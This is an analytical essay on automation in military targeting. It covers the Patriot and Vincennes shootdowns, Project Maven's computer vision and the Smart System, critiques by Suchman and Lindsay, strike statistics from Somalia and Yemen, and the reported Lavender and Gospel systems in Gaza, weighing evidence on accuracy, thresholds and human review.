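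The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Over 30 days, Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. If Patriot had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, a hypothetical rate, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. A crew should therefore not treat an alarm as certain when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

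The board found that the largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to these conditions. It also criticised the encrypted transponder system, whose failures the forces had already seen in exercises. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

Hawley traces the mismatch to Patriot's origins. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a false alarm from a passing aircraft was much less likely. The army at first told crews not to use this mode, but changed its approach after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned about over-trust in 1992, in an unpublished paper. He is describing his own foresight, but he wrote the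 warning 11 years before the shootdowns, which makes it stronger evidence than an explanation devised afterwards.

A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. He argues that a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one, whatever formal authority the crew has.

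### Silence as a sign of hostility

In both 1988 and 2003, crews treated a missing reply as evidence of an attack. The pilot of Flight 655 was probably not listening to the distress frequency, because he was busy with the take-off and with air-traffic controllers. If he heard the warnings, he may not have known that they were for him, because those from the Vincennes gave details such as a course and speed but not his transponder code. Only the last warning on that frequency, from the Sides, included the code, and Fogarty recommended that ships give it in future. In 2003, the Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder was not replying.

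The crews had some reason to treat silence as a sign of hostility, since an attacker may well stay silent. But harmless aircraft can be silent too, and neither crew had time to work out how often that happens. The people who wrote the warnings and the missile criteria had more time to question the assumption that a harmless aircraft would answer. Reflexivity at that stage could have helped a crew with only a minute to act.

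### How the navy and army approached automation

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use Aegis and Patriot to compare the organisations that operated them, the navy and the army. The two systems offered similar settings, from manual identification to automatic firing. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the army's training favoured "rote drills" over judgement. The navy gave its sailors a larger role. Several sailors would help identify an aircraft, and they could still do so manually when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A navy training manual warned that transponder equipment might malfunction.

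The comparison shows that similar machines can leave people with very different roles, but it explains the shootdowns less well. The navy manual dates from 1991, so it cannot show how the Vincennes crew had trained before the 1988 shootdown. Sailors following the manual also had to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they had not received the correct reply. They could therefore distrust their equipment and still shoot down an airliner.

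The crews also faced different pressures, since the Vincennes was already in a gunfight while the Patriot crews were watching for missiles. Three shootdowns by two organisations are too few to separate the effects of doctrine from those of stress, faulty equipment and bad luck.

The two cases show that people have erred both by overriding accurate data from a machine and by deferring to a wrong classification, so having a person make the decision is not enough to prevent mistakes. The army could not have solved its problem simply by leaving decisions to the crew, as the navy had in 1988. More operator control helps only if operators have the time and information to use it well. Hawley adds that in a mass missile attack, operators who intervene too much could leave their own side undefended. The shootdowns can't show which error is more common or how often an operator has prevented a wrongful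 launch. Researchers try to answer the first question with experiments on automation bias.

### Cummings's "moral buffer"

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former navy fighter pilot, argued in *Creating Moral Buffers in Weapon Control Interface Design* (2004) that an interface can also make operators feel psychologically distant from the people a weapon harms, because they see a symbol and press a button. If software recommended the target, operators may also feel that some of the responsibility lies with the software.

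Cummings drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. About 65 percent of volunteers continued to the maximum shock when the victim was in another room, 40 percent when the victim was in the same room, and 30 percent when they had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate. She also drew on accounts of how distance makes killing easier for soldiers.

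This evidence makes the idea plausible, but it concerns physical distance and obedience, not weapon interfaces. A direct test would show operators the same target and information on different displays and measure how readily they fired.

The shootdowns themselves provide little support for the idea that screens weaken the reluctance to kill. The Vincennes crew believed a fighter was coming to attack them, and fear explains their decision at least as well as emotional distance does. The Patriot crews thought they were firing at missiles, which carry nobody, so reluctance to kill would not have held them back even without a screen. They would have had reason to hesitate only if they had doubted that the targets were missiles.

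## Project Maven and the claim that AI makes targeting more accurate

Advocates of military AI argue that software could prevent misidentifications like those of 1988 and 2003. Project Maven is the US military's best-known attempt to use machine learning in targeting. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, launched it in April 2017 because drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it. *Sensing the Threat* (2026), a report from the American think tank SCSP, describes Maven's core function as finding and labelling objects in images and video.

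### From drone video to a map of targets

The name covers both the computer-vision models that find objects and the Maven Smart System, the software that shows targeting staffs the results.

To train a computer-vision model, people go through old footage, draw a box around each object of interest and label it from a fixed list. For Maven's first training set, they labelled 150,000 images using 38 categories. The model learns which visual patterns go with each label. Given new video, it draws its own boxes, typically with a score for how well each object fits its label. Someone has to decide how high the score must be before an analyst sees an alert. With a lower threshold, the software finds more of the trucks in a scene but also labels more sheds as trucks. It then attaches map coordinates, which a weapon needs, to the box.

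The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds under a $1.3 billion contract, combines these detections with satellite images, radar data and intercepted signals. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, compares it to Google Earth, with white dots on a map that give details such as coordinates, what is there, and whether it is friendly or hostile. The system also recommends weapons, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). As of March 2026, it used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. Maven began as a way to search for objects, but is now also used in the phases of the targeting cycle where people are supposed to weigh reasons.

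Google was an early contractor, hired to automate the labelling of drone video. More than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, and in June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Palantir took over. The army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the Smart System in August 2020, and the test went rather badly. By 2022 the corps had made the system central to its targeting, and by 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users. US forces relied on it heavily in the war with Iran, and in March 2026, during that war, the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding.

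The most quoted figure about Maven comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much else changed in those 19 years, and the baseline is uncertain. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has said that in 2003 it took roughly 50 to 100 people six months to plan about a thousand targets, though the two figures may cover different tasks. The Corps's figure measures labour, and it would be the same if the 20 people had chosen worse targets than the 2,000. A smaller staff also has fewer people who might object to a target.

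### Suchman's critique of accuracy

Lucy Suchman, a scholar of science and technology studies at Lancaster University, doubts that systems like Maven can make targeting accurate in the sense that matters morally. She had joined other academics in supporting the protest at Google. She makes her main argument in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020).

In claims about targeting, "accuracy" can mean hitting the chosen target or choosing the right one. During the Cold War, engineers called a nuclear missile accurate if it landed near a designated installation, and nobody doubted what the installation was. Officials later used similar language about drones. In 2012 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, suggested that because remotely piloted aircraft could hit a target precisely, no earlier weapon had been better at distinguishing a terrorist from innocent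 civilians. But a missile's guidance doesn't affect whether analysts have identified the right man, and if they haven't, a more precise missile is more likely to kill the wrong one.

Suchman supports this with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of 3,341 people killed by air strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. Only 52 of them, or 1.6 percent, were known high-value targets. The bureau identified 724 as civilians or children and classed the remaining 2,565 as "other". These figures show how little the public knows about whom the strikes killed, but not that the 2,565 were civilians. The strikes also predate Maven, so the figures reflect the choices of human analysts.

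Maven's computer vision identifies objects in images, such as trucks. This task falls between the two questions that Suchman separates. Even if the model identifies every truck correctly and the missiles hit every one, the staff can still be wrong about who is driving.

Suchman next argues that before anyone can train a model to find threats, someone has to decide what counts as a threat and label examples of it. Uniforms once helped with this, but in counterterrorism campaigns analysts rely on a person's behaviour, contacts and ethnicity. A press report on Maven mentioned an "ISIS pickup truck", and Suchman asks what its profile could be, since Islamic State drove the same trucks as everyone else. A few years earlier, a technologist at the arms company Northrop Grumman had proposed identifying enemies by their actions when they look the same as friends. Software can detect movement, so analysts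 treat movement as activity and activity as a sign of intent. But a man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch, and the video will look much the same. If the people who label the training footage guess that it shows "bomb-laying", the model will apply that label whenever it detects someone digging.

The Pentagon has never published the 38 categories, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them involved a guess about who is a threat. If they were all plain objects, such as cars and buildings, that guess would come later, when an analyst interprets the model's output. Suchman's point would still hold, but it would apply more to the analysts and their orders than to the model.

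### Situational awareness and the closed world

Suchman's *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2022) examines what the military hopes to gain from this data, which officers call situational awareness. The standard definition, by the former air force chief scientist Mica Endsley, is perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Situational awareness is part of a model of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side tends to win.

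Suchman objects that this model treats war as a "closed world", a term from the historian Paul Edwards. It assumes that the situation exists independently of the people watching it, that enough data can describe it completely, and that anything ambiguous is noise that better software can filter out. Edwards's example was Igloo White, a US operation during the Vietnam War that planted sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail and ran the campaign from a computer centre in Thailand. Official reports of success differed widely from what independent observers and American soldiers saw on the ground.

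An army also changes the situation it observes, an example of what Wynne calls indeterminacy. People who fear strikes may travel at different hours, which can look suspicious from the air. Military exercises rarely reveal this problem because their organisers choose the targets in advance. They can measure how fast a unit finds a vehicle that everyone agrees is hostile, but not whether the unit would pick the right vehicle in a real town.

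This is why Suchman expects more data to make matters worse. Her evidence includes a study by Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international security who served with a US special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province. Lindsay found that the unit's targeting process reinforced its narrow view of the province and its preference for raids. The unit looked for and found people to raid, but learned little about anyone else. A faster system would have given it more targets of the same kind.

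The second analyst in Christo's case asked these questions, about how somebody made the list and whom they counted as an enemy. With Maven, people decide much of this before a dot appears on the map, and the officer looking at the dot may not know that there was anything to decide. Reflexivity therefore depends on the people who choose the categories, label the footage and set the threshold. Outsiders can dispute a written list of categories, like the collateral damage tables, but only if they can read it. The Pentagon has withheld all 5,000 of its documents on Google's part in the project. In a later essay, *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, Suchman notes that neither the Pentagon nor allied militaries publish the details needed to judge whether such systems are valid.

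Suchman concludes that automated analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" unlawful and discriminatory strikes, but the argument doesn't support a claim that strong. It shows that better image recognition can't settle who is a legitimate target, not that recognition never helps. If a model detects three children in the yard of a house, the commander has a reason to wait, whether or not the man inside is a legitimate target.

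### The case for better sensing

In 2021, Maven's founder, Robert Work, made the moral case for AI by citing a Center for Naval Analyses study of almost a thousand engagements in Afghanistan. In half the cases where US forces hit a non-combatant or a protected site, a person had misidentified the target. Work argued that AI would save lives if it identified targets better. He called this a hypothesis "to be proven" and concluded that the military had a moral duty to find out whether it was true. Suchman quotes the passage as an example of poor reasoning. I think it is a reasonable argument for research and testing, but a poor one for using Maven in combat before it had been tested.

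The reply is stronger for some mistakes than for others. In *"Mistakes" in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) discuss the 2015 US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 staff and patients, and a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians, including an aid worker for an American charity. Software that compared every aimpoint with a list of hospitals could plausibly have raised an alarm in Kunduz. In Kabul, better detection might have revealed more of the people nearby, but recognising the aid worker's car as a car would not have helped, because the mistake was about what he was doing with it.

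There is little public evidence of how well Maven's models recognise objects. Manson reports that the first generation detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Military Times cites Defense Department data that put correct identification at roughly 60 percent. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2017, so the early figures are a poor guide to current models. A single percentage is also hard to interpret, because 60 percent accuracy could mean that a model misses four military trucks in ten, which wastes an opportunity, or that it mistakes four school buses in ten for military trucks, which could lead to a massacre. Work's argument depends on whether a person using the model makes fewer mistakes than the same person without it.

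Even if AI did make targeting more accurate, more civilians could die. Suppose a staff carries out 100 strikes a year and picks the wrong target in ten of them. Software halves its error rate to 5 percent but also helps it find enough targets for 300 strikes. It now hits the wrong target 15 times a year. A commander might defend this if the 300 strikes ended the war sooner, but that defence rests on the military value of the extra strikes, not on accuracy.

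### Lindsay on institutions

Lindsay, whose fieldwork Suchman uses, takes a more conditional view in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). Commercial AI works well because businesses have plenty of data, many chances to train their models, and laws and institutions that keep their problems fairly stable. War offers much less of this. Lindsay therefore expects armies to use AI mainly where they can make the work orderly enough for it.

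He also argues that people focus too much on machines replacing humans. When something becomes cheaper, whatever people use with it becomes more valuable, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. By that reasoning, if detection becomes cheaper, armies need more people who can judge what the detections mean. An army that cuts 2,000 people to 20 may lose the people it now needs most, if many of the other 1,980 made those judgements.

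Lindsay revives an argument from the 1980s by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas pointed out that programmers must make assumptions about what enemy weapons look like, and the enemy can change them on the day of battle. The Patriot's overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles were an assumption of this kind. Parnas also argued that no one could test the missile-defence system under realistic conditions beforehand. Most military software becomes reliable through repeated repairs in the field, but he noted that a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for them.

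Between the poor test in 2020 and its success in 2022, the XVIII Airborne Corps had time for its officers to work alongside software engineers who kept changing the system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that the main obstacle to similar tools for supply and air planning is getting data that units keep in their own slides and spreadsheets. Both observations fit Lindsay's view that performance depends on the organisation as much as the model.

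On this account, Maven could be very good at counting warships in a harbour and bad at finding insurgents in a market town, where the categories are disputed and nobody can easily confirm the answer. Suchman's objections apply most strongly to the second task. Lindsay, too, warns that automation may lead to unnoticed suffering in long, limited conflicts.

### The strike near Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was trained on the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was getting a lift home from his job at an olive press. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), an analysis for Airwars based partly on Manson's book, the journalist Namir Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in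 an attack, which killed Barakat's two friends and blew off his right arm.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is true, the model's detection was correct, since there was a vehicle on the road. People then had to decide whether it was a threat, probably in a hurry and with soldiers on the ground nearby. The case illustrates Suchman's distinction and shows that a correct detection can lead to deaths by forcing a decision that nobody would otherwise have faced. It doesn't show that AI performed worse than a person would have, because a human lookout who spotted the vehicle might have prompted the same decision. The public record doesn't show what the commander saw, how long he had, or whether anyone suggested that the men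 might be farm workers.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's analysis also covers Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, according to Manson. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007, and Shabibi compared its records for the two years before Maven's arrival with those for the two years after. The table gives the figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), with deaths per strike calculated from them.

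| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths comes from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The increase in harm per strike is weaker evidence because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine. With numbers this small, the gap between one in seven and one in five could easily be chance.

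In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike without any AI. The looser rules were in force for the last nine months of the "before" period, so a better comparison would treat those months separately. If strikes and deaths had already risen by the autumn of 2017, Maven could not have caused that rise.

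Strike counts from later years also suggest that policy mattered more than technology. *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*, in The Nation, counts 219 US strikes in Somalia during Trump's first term and 51 under President Biden, when Maven was more capable and far more widespread.

Nobody outside the Pentagon knows which of the 153 strikes involved Maven. Officials publicly disagree about when it was first used in combat. According to TechSpot, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, said this happened after 7 October 2023. Somalia comes under a different command, so Moore's date may not apply there, but it conflicts with Manson's account of Barisha. If Maven was mostly being tested in Somalia in 2018, it may have influenced few strikes.

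The count of victims is also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia: a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018. The Pulitzer Center (2023) reported that a Pentagon inquiry into that strike found the forces had followed standard procedures. Because the military finds so few of its own mistakes, it will have trouble telling whether a new tool reduces them.

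Shabibi acknowledges most of these problems. The version published by The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, although the headline suggests that Maven caused the deaths. The data also can't rule out that Maven prevented some deaths, since Airwars's records would not include a strike that an officer called off after seeing a family on the screen.

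Better disclosure would not be enough if the military keeps no record of what the software contributed. In February 2024, Moore said Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes in Iraq had caused one civilian casualty, and Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) reports that Central Command has since said it "did not know" about AI's role. To test Work's hypothesis, investigators would need a log of which targets Maven proposed, which ones people rejected, and what each strike hit.

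### Two campaigns in Yemen

Luke Moffett, a law professor at Queen's University Belfast who wrote *Algorithms of War*, argues in *The Human Cost of AI in War* (2026) that precision is not enough to limit civilian casualties. Two recent US campaigns against the Houthi movement in Yemen are a useful case because Maven was probably available in both. The first began under Biden in January 2024, after the date Moore gives for Maven's first use in combat, and the second ran from March to May 2025 under Trump. *Point, click, destroy* (2026) reports that Maven has detected rocket launchers in Yemen.

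The second campaign included the three strikes in which the Pentagon admits killing 153 civilians. US air operations in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia killed 2.3 civilians for every combatant in the first months of Trump's second term, according to an investigation by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism summarised in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*. That was the highest ratio under any president the investigation examined.

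If US forces used Maven in both campaigns, its presence alone can't explain why the second was so deadly. The investigation linked civilian harm to the rules for authorising strikes, which had changed again. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) reports that in January 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended a requirement for White House approval of strikes outside formally designated war zones. The campaigns may also have differed in their targets and in how heavily staffs relied on Maven, but the Pentagon has not published the strike records that would settle either point. Moffett's claim is still a fair reading of the outcome, because Maven did not prevent heavy civilian losses in 2025, whatever its effect on accuracy.

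## Lavender and the Gospel: machine-generated targets in Gaza

Israeli soldiers have told journalists far more about their army's targeting software than anyone has revealed about Maven. Almost all spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military denies their most serious claims. Soldiers used the software in the war that began after Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths (Ben Daniel, 2026, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*). The ministry does not separate fighters from civilians.

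### What the systems do

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other objects to attack. The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) describes it as a tool that combines separate datasets and suggests which objects an analyst should examine for links to an armed group. In the Washington Post investigation *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, Dwoskin (2024) reported that one algorithm searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas uses to hide the digging for buried rockets. This resembles Maven's object detection, and an analyst can look at the photograph and disagree with the result.

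The Gospel greatly increased the supply of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system produced 100 a day. In the first 35 days of the war, the military attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, according to +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*. In the 2014 war, it attacked at most about 120 a day.

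Officers say Lavender gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. A separate program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family's home, where the air force could bomb him.

### What the officers claim and what the military admits

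Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. He interviewed six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. The Israeli military admits that it uses Lavender and the Gospel but disputes what they do and how much its analysts rely on them.

| | Anonymous officers | The Israeli military |
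|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores people and at its peak marked 37,000 as suspected fighters | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack |
| Errors | About 10 percent in a sample | The tools reduce errors (it gives no rate) |
| Review of junior suspects | About 20 seconds, to check that the target was male | An analyst must examine the evidence independently, and an authorised officer must approve the target |
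| Civilian deaths allowed per junior suspect | Up to 15 or 20 | No automatic limit, because commanders assess each strike |

The support for these claims varies. Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B, gave the figure of 20 seconds. One officer put the limit on civilian deaths at 20 and another at 15.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. Both could be accurate if commanders waived the rules or staff ignored them. But the IDF also denied, in a statement to the Guardian, using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and this denial is not very credible. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that rated people by their likeness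 to known militants, and said his staff then chose a threshold. The lecture, as +972 Magazine quotes it, does not name Lavender, but three people told Dwoskin that Lavender gives each person such a score.

Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people, and their account of the review is a little milder. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. Two people said the military reduced this to one when the war started. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without any confirmation. Vetting a target from either system took between three minutes and five hours, so the 20-second check was probably not universal.

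More testimony appeared in 2026 in *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It features 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence personnel. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) reports their claim that the military approved up to 500 civilian deaths to kill one important target. JNS's *IDF rejects 'NAZA' claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* reports the military's reply that it had never approved a strike with an expected toll anywhere near 500. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that only one interviewee supports the figure and that the filmmakers did not ask the military for comment before release. The film also draws on Abraham's earlier reporting, so its 24 witnesses do not independently confirm the accounts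 of the first six.

The military also objected that the interviewees had seen only the early, intelligence stages of targeting and not the later work of planners, lawyers and commanders. This objection is reasonable when an analyst describes how commanders weighed civilian deaths, but it applies less to the officer Abraham calls A., who worked in a target operation room and said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

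The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak go further. Their analysis, which they discuss in the interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), found that Lavender violates the law of war. How far others accept that finding will depend partly on the disputed facts, since a database that analysts only consult would be easier to defend.

Nobody outside the military knows how many strikes began with a Lavender score, where officers set the threshold on a given day, or how many of the people they marked were fighters. The Associated Press found that by March 2024 the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen to nearly 200 times its pre-war level (Fortune, 2025), but that figure does not separate targeting from other uses. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the military used AI more for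 speed than for accuracy, and that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the systems.

### How a score becomes a list of targets

Developers train a system like Lavender on data about people the army has already labelled as fighters, and the model learns what those people have in common. A source who worked with Lavender's data scientists said the scientists used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers, who do rescue work. Someone whose phone calls follow a similar pattern to a rescue worker's could then receive a high score even if they have never handled a weapon.

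Lavender's features, meaning the traits that fighters have in common, reportedly include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing one's address or phone number. On 13 October 2023, the military told 1.1 million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes, and by the end of November the war had displaced about 1.7 million, according to the UN. Families who flee change their address, sometimes repeatedly, and lend each other phones. Unless the developers corrected for this, the military's evacuation order made civilians look more like fighters, a problem Wynne calls indeterminacy.

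The model only ranks people. Someone has to choose a threshold, and everyone above it goes on the target list.

In an invented example, a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. At a middle threshold, the model flags 90 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of everyone else. That gives 27,000 correct flags and 9,700 wrong ones, so about 26 percent of the people on the list are not fighters. The share is this high because there are about 32 times as many non-fighters as fighters, so even a 1 percent error rate among non-fighters produces many wrong flags.

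| Threshold | Share of fighters flagged | Share of others flagged | Fighters on the list | Others on the list | Share of the list who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 21,000 | 1,940 | 8% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| Low | 95% | 3% | 28,500 | 29,100 | 51% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low adds 1,500 fighters and 19,400 other people to the list. That is about 13 non-fighters for each additional fighter, far more than the average for the whole list. The easiest fighters to recognise are already on the list, so the army has to accept more and more mistakes to find the rest.

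The example is not an estimate of Lavender's accuracy, although its middle list happens to be close in size to Lavender's reported 37,000. The officers' 90 percent also measures something different from the 90 percent in the example. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked, and judged that it had marked 90 percent of them correctly. The equivalent figure in the example, at the middle threshold, is 74 percent.

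If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were mistakes. Several hundred names are enough for a fairly precise estimate, but it is less clear what the staff counted as correct. +972 Magazine first describes the check as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", and later treats the other 10 percent as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a policeman might count as affiliated without being a fighter. If the staff used the broader meaning, more than 10 percent of the people on the list may have been unlawful targets.

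The result also applied only to the threshold in use at the time. B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. The system then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Unless somebody repeated the check at the lower threshold, the 10 percent figure was out of date.

### Why the threshold is a moral decision

Whoever sets the threshold decides how many non-fighters the army will mark for death to reach one more fighter. In the example, choosing the low threshold over the middle one means accepting 13 non-fighters for each additional fighter. The First Additional Protocol, which Israel has not joined, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but does not specify how much doubt. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to make a moral judgement before any operator has seen a name. The operator can reject an individual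 man but cannot tell from his file what trade-off put him on the list.

Wrongly flagging men as fighters also loosens any limit on civilian deaths. Suppose officers use the middle threshold and may kill up to 20 civilians with each target. Since more than a quarter of the targets are not fighters, the limit in effect allows about 27 civilian deaths for each fighter killed, not counting the wrongly flagged men.

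One officer said of these errors, "Mistakes were treated statistically." In Knight's terms, the army treated misidentification as a risk, like the champagne maker's burst bottles.

The review that officers describe could not have corrected many of these mistakes. The officers listened for a male voice because they assumed that the armed groups' military wings had no women. Suppose that half of the 9,700 people wrongly flagged at the middle threshold were women. The check would remove those 4,850 women and leave 4,850 men. If nearly all 9,700 were men, it would remove almost nobody. B. said that the most common mistake was to bomb a man who had been given a fighter's phone, such as the fighter's son or older brother. A man like this would also pass the check because his voice is male.

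Estimates of how many civilians were in a building could be just as crude. A soldier told Dwoskin about a campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower to estimate how many people were still in the district, then divided by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. The method missed people whose phones were switched off and children who had none. It also applied a district's average to a single building, so if four-fifths of the residents had left and the rest had crowded into a few houses, those full houses would still get a green light. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

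### Machine influence or command policy

One main explanation for what happened to human review is that the software made it a formality by producing more names than people could check and encouraging them to trust the scores. The other is that commanders wanted many targets quickly, relaxed the rules to get them, and would have caused much the same destruction with other tools. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, took the second view in The National (2024). He warned against jumping to conclusions, because the military had not given outsiders access to its systems, and said that if things were going wrong, people had set the wrong rules.

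The order of events supports Omand. The officers say the military first decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. Previously it had marked a few dozen senior men, after a long investigation of each. It turned to Lavender because it could not investigate tens of thousands of people that way.

Commanders also changed the casualty limit without changing the software. B. recalled that in the first week the limit was 15 civilians for each junior suspect. It then fell to five, which made it "really difficult" to attack men at home with their families, and later rose again. If that is right, the number of families the air force bombed depended heavily on a limit that commanders could change overnight. One official told +972 Magazine that in the past, commanders would not always approve a strike even when the expected toll was five. In the new war, an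 order called "Collateral Damage 5" authorised strikes on every target with an expected toll of five or fewer.

Much of the early bombing did not require a score for any individual. In the first five days, the military classed 1,329 of its 2,687 targets as "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings. Officers said these strikes were meant to pressure Hamas through the population, while the military said each had a legitimate military target. By the end of the second week, Gaza's dead included about 3,000 children, women and elderly men. The military approved automatic use of Lavender's lists at around that time, so automatic use cannot explain most of these deaths. But the Gospel may have contributed to them, and officers were already using Lavender as an aid. Officers also gave conflicting dates for the mass bombing of junior suspects. One said it ended after a week or two, and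 another said it grew to include everyone on Lavender's list several weeks into the war.

A lack of time seems a poor explanation for the 20-second check. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock, according to Dwoskin. Suppose 100 of them were on duty at any moment and only checked Lavender's names. They could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 people in 370 hours, or a little over two weeks. They had other work, and an hour might not be enough, but a slower campaign would have left time for a real review. One officer who defended the lists said it was not worth investing that time in a junior militant, which is a judgement about priorities.

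Automation bias does not describe this behaviour very well either, because these officers said they knew the error rate and had orders to accept it.

Some of the testimony suggests the software mattered. One officer added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision, and that senior commanders did not make such decisions. Without the software, nobody of his rank could have put 1,200 families in danger in a day, and he might have been more likely to recognize what he was doing. Senior commanders received reports that did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, so they could not easily tell when to ask for more evidence.

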